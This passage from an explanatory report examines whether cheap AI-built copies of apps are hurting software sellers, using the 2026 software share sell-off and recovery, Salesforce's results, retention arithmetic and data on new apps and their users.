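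Copyright is unlikely to restore the protection apps had when code was expensive to write. It works best against people who take the code itself, and a copier with a coding agent doesn't need to. A valid patent can keep rivals out for longer, but ordinary app features seldom qualify for one. Even a copier who loses a copyright case can often have an agent replace the infringing parts and then release the app again. Altai needed eight programmers and six months to rewrite the infringing parts of its program without AI.

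## What do company results and share prices show?

US software shares fell by about a quarter in early 2026, largely because investors feared AI, but had regained most of the loss by October. Salesforce and Microsoft kept growing, while new apps multiplied without attracting more users. There is little sign so far that established sellers are losing customers to copies. But share prices partly reflect guesses about the future, and when customers want to leave, sales figures take time to show it.

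### The fall in early 2026

Software shares were already falling before Anthropic released the Claude Cowork plugins that are usually blamed for the drop. The S&P North American Software Index lost 15% in January, according to SmarterX's *The 'SaaSpocalypse' Just Wiped $300 Billion Off Software Stocks in Two Days*. Anthropic introduced Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January, and on 30 January released 11 plugins that adapt it to jobs such as sales, legal work and financial analysis. A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares then fell 6% in one day, according to Outlook Business' *SaaSpocalypse Explained* (2026). LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell 20% in a day, and Thomson Reuters fell nearly 16%.

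Estimates of the total loss differ widely because they cover different companies and periods. Outlook Business gives nearly $285 billion for the first sell-off. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) gives about $1 trillion between 28 January and 10 February. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* gives about $2 trillion, apparently measured from the sector's peak in September 2025.

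Software shares fell again on 20 February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software, lost almost 25% in one session, and the security companies CrowdStrike, Okta and Zscaler also fell. PYMNTS's *AI Coding Agents Spark Selloff, but Enterprise Software Holds Its Ground* reports that Forrester called some of this damage "sentiment contagion". In the spring, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos set off another round of falls. By then the S&P 500 Software & Services Index was down 25.5% for the year, according to Reuters figures in *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026).

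Fortune (2026) describes two reasons investors gave for selling: companies might ask an AI model to do the work directly, or have coding agents write software for them. Neither involves a rival selling a copy, and none of the January plugins was a copy of an existing app. So even if investors were right to sell, they were mostly worried about risks other than cloning.

Dubach cites a Bank of America analyst who saw a contradiction in how investors were valuing companies. Investors were marking down companies that build AI data centres because the spending might not pay off, while also assuming that AI would destroy software companies. But both could happen if AI companies compete hard enough. They could ruin software sellers' profits and still earn little themselves, because most of the benefit would go to customers.

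### The recovery

The table follows IGV, a fund that holds a broad range of software shares. The two approximate prices come from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Price of one share in the fund |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 (peak) | about $117 |
| Early February 2026 | $79.65 |
| 13 April 2026 | about $79 |
| 26 August 2026 | $101.85 |
| 12 October 2026 | $111.31 |

Investors argued all summer about whether the "SaaSpocalypse", the sell-off in software shares over fears about AI, had ended. In late August, shares in Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, fell 12% on such fears (24/7 Wall St., *IGV Archives*). Soon afterwards, investors withdrew $700 million from the software fund IGV in a single session, hours before strong results from the data company Snowflake lifted the sector (Ehsan, 2026, *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours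 Before Snowflake Reignited Software*).

By 12 October the fund had gained 41% in six months, about twice as much as a fund of large Nasdaq companies. In *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, Ehsan (2026) argues that profits rarely grow that fast, so the valuation multiple, the price investors pay for each dollar of expected profit, had probably risen. If expected profits rose 7%, the multiple must have risen by about 32%, since 1.07 × 1.32 = 1.41. Ehsan gives no actual multiples, but the reasoning is sound, and it means one season of weak forecasts could undo much of the gain.

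By late November the software part of the S&P 500 was slightly down for the year, according to هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation. That average hides very different results:

| Company | Share price, 2026 to late November |
| --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks (security) | up 89% |
| CrowdStrike (security) | up 72% |
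| Salesforce, Adobe | down more than 30% each |
| Intuit | down 58% |

Investors decided that large customer bases and private data would protect some companies. They also expected AI-driven hacking to increase demand for security software. CrowdStrike is a reason to distrust one-day reactions. Investors sold its shares in February and again in the spring because they thought AI would hurt the company, but by November they considered it a winner. A strategist at the investment firm Man Group called the year a guessing game.

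### Studies of which shares moved

Two academic studies have tried to measure these reactions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at the shares of 31 companies around 24 February. Over three days, shares in the eight companies that service older computer systems did about 2.6 percentage points worse than the others, after allowing for each company's exposure to such systems. With so few companies, the result is only borderline statistically significant. Shares in the same eight companies hardly moved on average around a second event, on 5 March.

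*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers US companies in general, ranking them by how closely their shares had tracked AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Across 29 releases of leading AI models, the top group beat the bottom group by 1.7 percentage points within about a week of a release, or 0.9 points after allowing for other common patterns in share returns. Investors seem to treat a better model as good news for some companies and bad news for others, but the effect of a typical release is far smaller than the falls of early 2026. Neither study can show whether investors feared copies, fewer users or something else.

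### How shares can fall when nothing has happened yet

A share is worth the profits its owner expects, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. If profits grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, the simplest formula is:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Suppose investors require an 8% annual return from a company and expect its profit to grow 4% a year over the long term. The company is then worth 25 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to about 2.7%, it is worth just under 19 times, a fall of about a quarter. A modest cut to long-term growth forecasts would therefore have been enough to explain the fall in early 2026, even if no one believed that software companies were finished.

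Interest rates can have the same effect. If the required return rises from 8% to 9% and growth stays at 4%, the value falls from 25 to 20 times profit, even if customers' behavior doesn't change. The research firm IBRS argues in *SaaSpocalypse?* (2026) that people unfairly blamed AI for share price falls that owed more to rising yields on US government debt, among other causes.

Interest rates probably explain only part of the fall in software shares. Chip makers' shares also depend heavily on profits far in the future, yet they rose strongly in early 2026 while software fell. Rates also can't explain why legal publishers' shares dropped just after Anthropic released a legal plugin.

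### What Salesforce's results show

On 2 December Salesforce reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to October, up 13% from a year earlier, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributes the fall to the company's forecast of 8–10% growth for the next quarter. The forecast's midpoint was only about 1% below the revenue analysts expected.

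The apparent slowdown from 13% is mostly an accounting effect. Salesforce finished buying Informatica, a data company, in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), and nothing to the same quarter a year earlier. Without it, revenue would have grown 8% to 9%. That is a respectable rate for a company that expects over $46 billion in annual sales, and it would be unlikely if customers were leaving in large numbers.

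Salesforce's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. A price war would normally lower it, and so would AI features, because the seller pays for computing each time a customer uses one, as Bain points out. But cost cuts can hide both effects. Net income fell 2.5% and free cash flow fell 33%. Earnings per share rose 13% only because there were about 14% fewer shares.

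Salesforce's signed contracts give some idea of its future revenue. Customers had signed for $33.6 billion of services due within a year, up 14%, and $65.3 billion in total, up 10% (Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026)). The part due more than a year ahead therefore grew by only about 6%. Chief executive Marc Benioff told analysts that the company had lengthened its contracts across all types of customer. If so, the longer contracts have not yet made much difference to the total.

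Salesforce's acquisitions suggest it thinks features aren't most of what a software company is worth. It has bought the customer service start-up Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to pay about $5.6 billion for Braze and $2.7 billion for Cresta. Salesforce has given coding agents to 15,000 engineers, who could presumably rebuild many of these companies' features for far less than the combined $11.9 billion. It evidently expects to get something else for its money, such as customers, staff or a head start, though it could be overpaying.

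### Prices, seats and retention

Revenue is an imperfect measure of whether copies are hurting a seller. In the earlier example, the incumbent kept its customer but had to cut its price from $100 to about $81 because of a $40 copy. The damage would first appear in the price per user, which most sellers don't publish.

Microsoft's revenue per Microsoft 365 seat rose by roughly 10% in the year to mid-2026, so its customers aren't yet forcing its prices down. But Microsoft is unusually well protected, and its success is weak evidence of how a company with one easily copied product would do.

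A common measure of how well a seller keeps its customers is net revenue retention:

net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from those customers

Suppose customers who paid $100 million last year cancel $5 million of it, cut $8 million worth of seats and buy $17 million of new AI features. Net revenue retention is 104%, which looks healthy even though the seller has lost 13% of its old business. Nor can readers tell from that figure whether customers switched to a copy, used an AI assistant instead or had fewer workers who needed the software.

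Long contracts also delay the evidence. If a third of a seller's customers renew each year and all of them demand 19% off, revenue falls by about 6% after one year, 13% after two and 19% after three. If the seller also sells existing customers 10% more each year, it will still report growth of about 3% in the first year. Salesforce's 2026 figures are therefore consistent either with few customers wanting to leave or with a problem that won't appear until 2027 or 2028.

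### New apps and their users

More new apps are appearing, as we would expect if copying has become easy. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. It reached 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier (Tilley (2026)). Over the first half of 2026, new apps doubled while downloads rose only 2% (Mendes (2026)).

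Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed each month's new apps for three months to measure how many people used them. They counted ratings for App Store apps and downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions.

| | New releases per month | Total early use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone apps | from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 | Flat |
| Android apps | from about 42,000 to 60,000 | Flat |
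| Chrome extensions | from about 5,000 to 13,000 | Falling, as before |

On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the extra apps mostly don't reach users, but they can't tell whether the apps are worse or people have no time to discover them.

The number of apps that find a small audience may still have grown. If 21% of 40,000 new apps a month passed 10 ratings, that was 8,400 apps. If 14% passed at the early 2026 pace of about 78,600 a month, that would be about 11,000. More newcomers would then be sharing the same number of users, as in the earlier model of a market that becomes cheaper to enter. But most of these apps aren't copies of anything in particular, and ratings don't measure how many people pay. Demirer and colleagues also leave out most business software, where the largest profits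 are.

Malo and colleagues looked for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found 575 candidates. A third of them date from after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. To see whether people were switching, they used data from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. AppFlowy, an alternative to Notion, had only 2.4% as many installs as Notion, whose installs had grown about tenfold since 2019. Bruno did much better against Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, with 54% as many installs. But Postman's installs had also more than doubled, and Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so it isn't a product of the new tools.

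US investment figures don't show a move away from bought software either. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote in-house fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures end before the strongest agents appeared. They also measure in-house software by its developers' pay, so they would not rise if a team used agents to write twice as much for the same pay.

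### Single-purpose products

Some small products that do one thing are losing users without being copied, even though they should be the easiest to copy. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) reports that US revenue from productivity apps roughly doubled, driven by ChatGPT and Claude, while general assistants squeezed specialised tools such as the writing checker Grammarly. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct an email doesn't need a cheaper copy of Grammarly. Malo and colleagues found no new open-source alternatives to QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, perhaps for the same reason.

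Stack Overflow has had the steepest decline. Programmers asked about 113,000 questions a month there in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, and the lost questions didn't go to a copy of the site. AI isn't the only cause, since the number had already dropped by 37% between 2017 and 2022.

The evidence is different for tools that an assistant can't easily replace, such as the screen recorder Screen Studio. Malo and colleagues found six open-source alternatives to it, all of which appeared after February 2025. If copies are going to push prices down, they should do so first for products like this.

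### Which explanation fits best?

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals sell cheap copies | Newcomers win customers and prices fall | Many newcomers, few users, no clear fall in prices |
| AI does the job without the app | Users stop needing the product and don't move to a copy | Stack Overflow and Grammarly fit |
| Customers employ fewer people | Customers stay but pay for fewer seats | Microsoft's seats still grew 6% |
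| Budgets move to AI | New purchases slow, but few customers cancel | Some buyers describe doing this |
| Interest rates rise | Shares that depend on distant profits fall together | Chip shares rose while software fell |

The second explanation fits the worst-hit companies best. LegalZoom and Intuit sell help with tasks such as preparing a document or a tax return. People can increasingly ask an assistant to do these tasks, so an assistant could take TurboTax's customers without reproducing the software.

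The fall in Salesforce's share price fits the worry about seats better than the worry about copying. Bain gives the example of a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and uses an AI agent for the remaining work. The seller loses 10% of its revenue from that customer, even if nobody can copy its product. Benioff insists that Salesforce's seats are "durable", and its sales support that for now, so investors are reacting to losses they expect.

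The fall in Adobe's share price is the hardest to interpret because several explanations apply. People can ask an AI model for a picture instead of making one in Photoshop, and design teams may need fewer seats. ArtCraft also released free copies of Adobe's apps, but only in October, and investors had been selling Adobe's shares since at least the spring. The copies can't have caused the earlier falls, although investors may have expected them. Adobe's renewals in 2027 will be a better test, because customers will be able to try a free copy before they sign.
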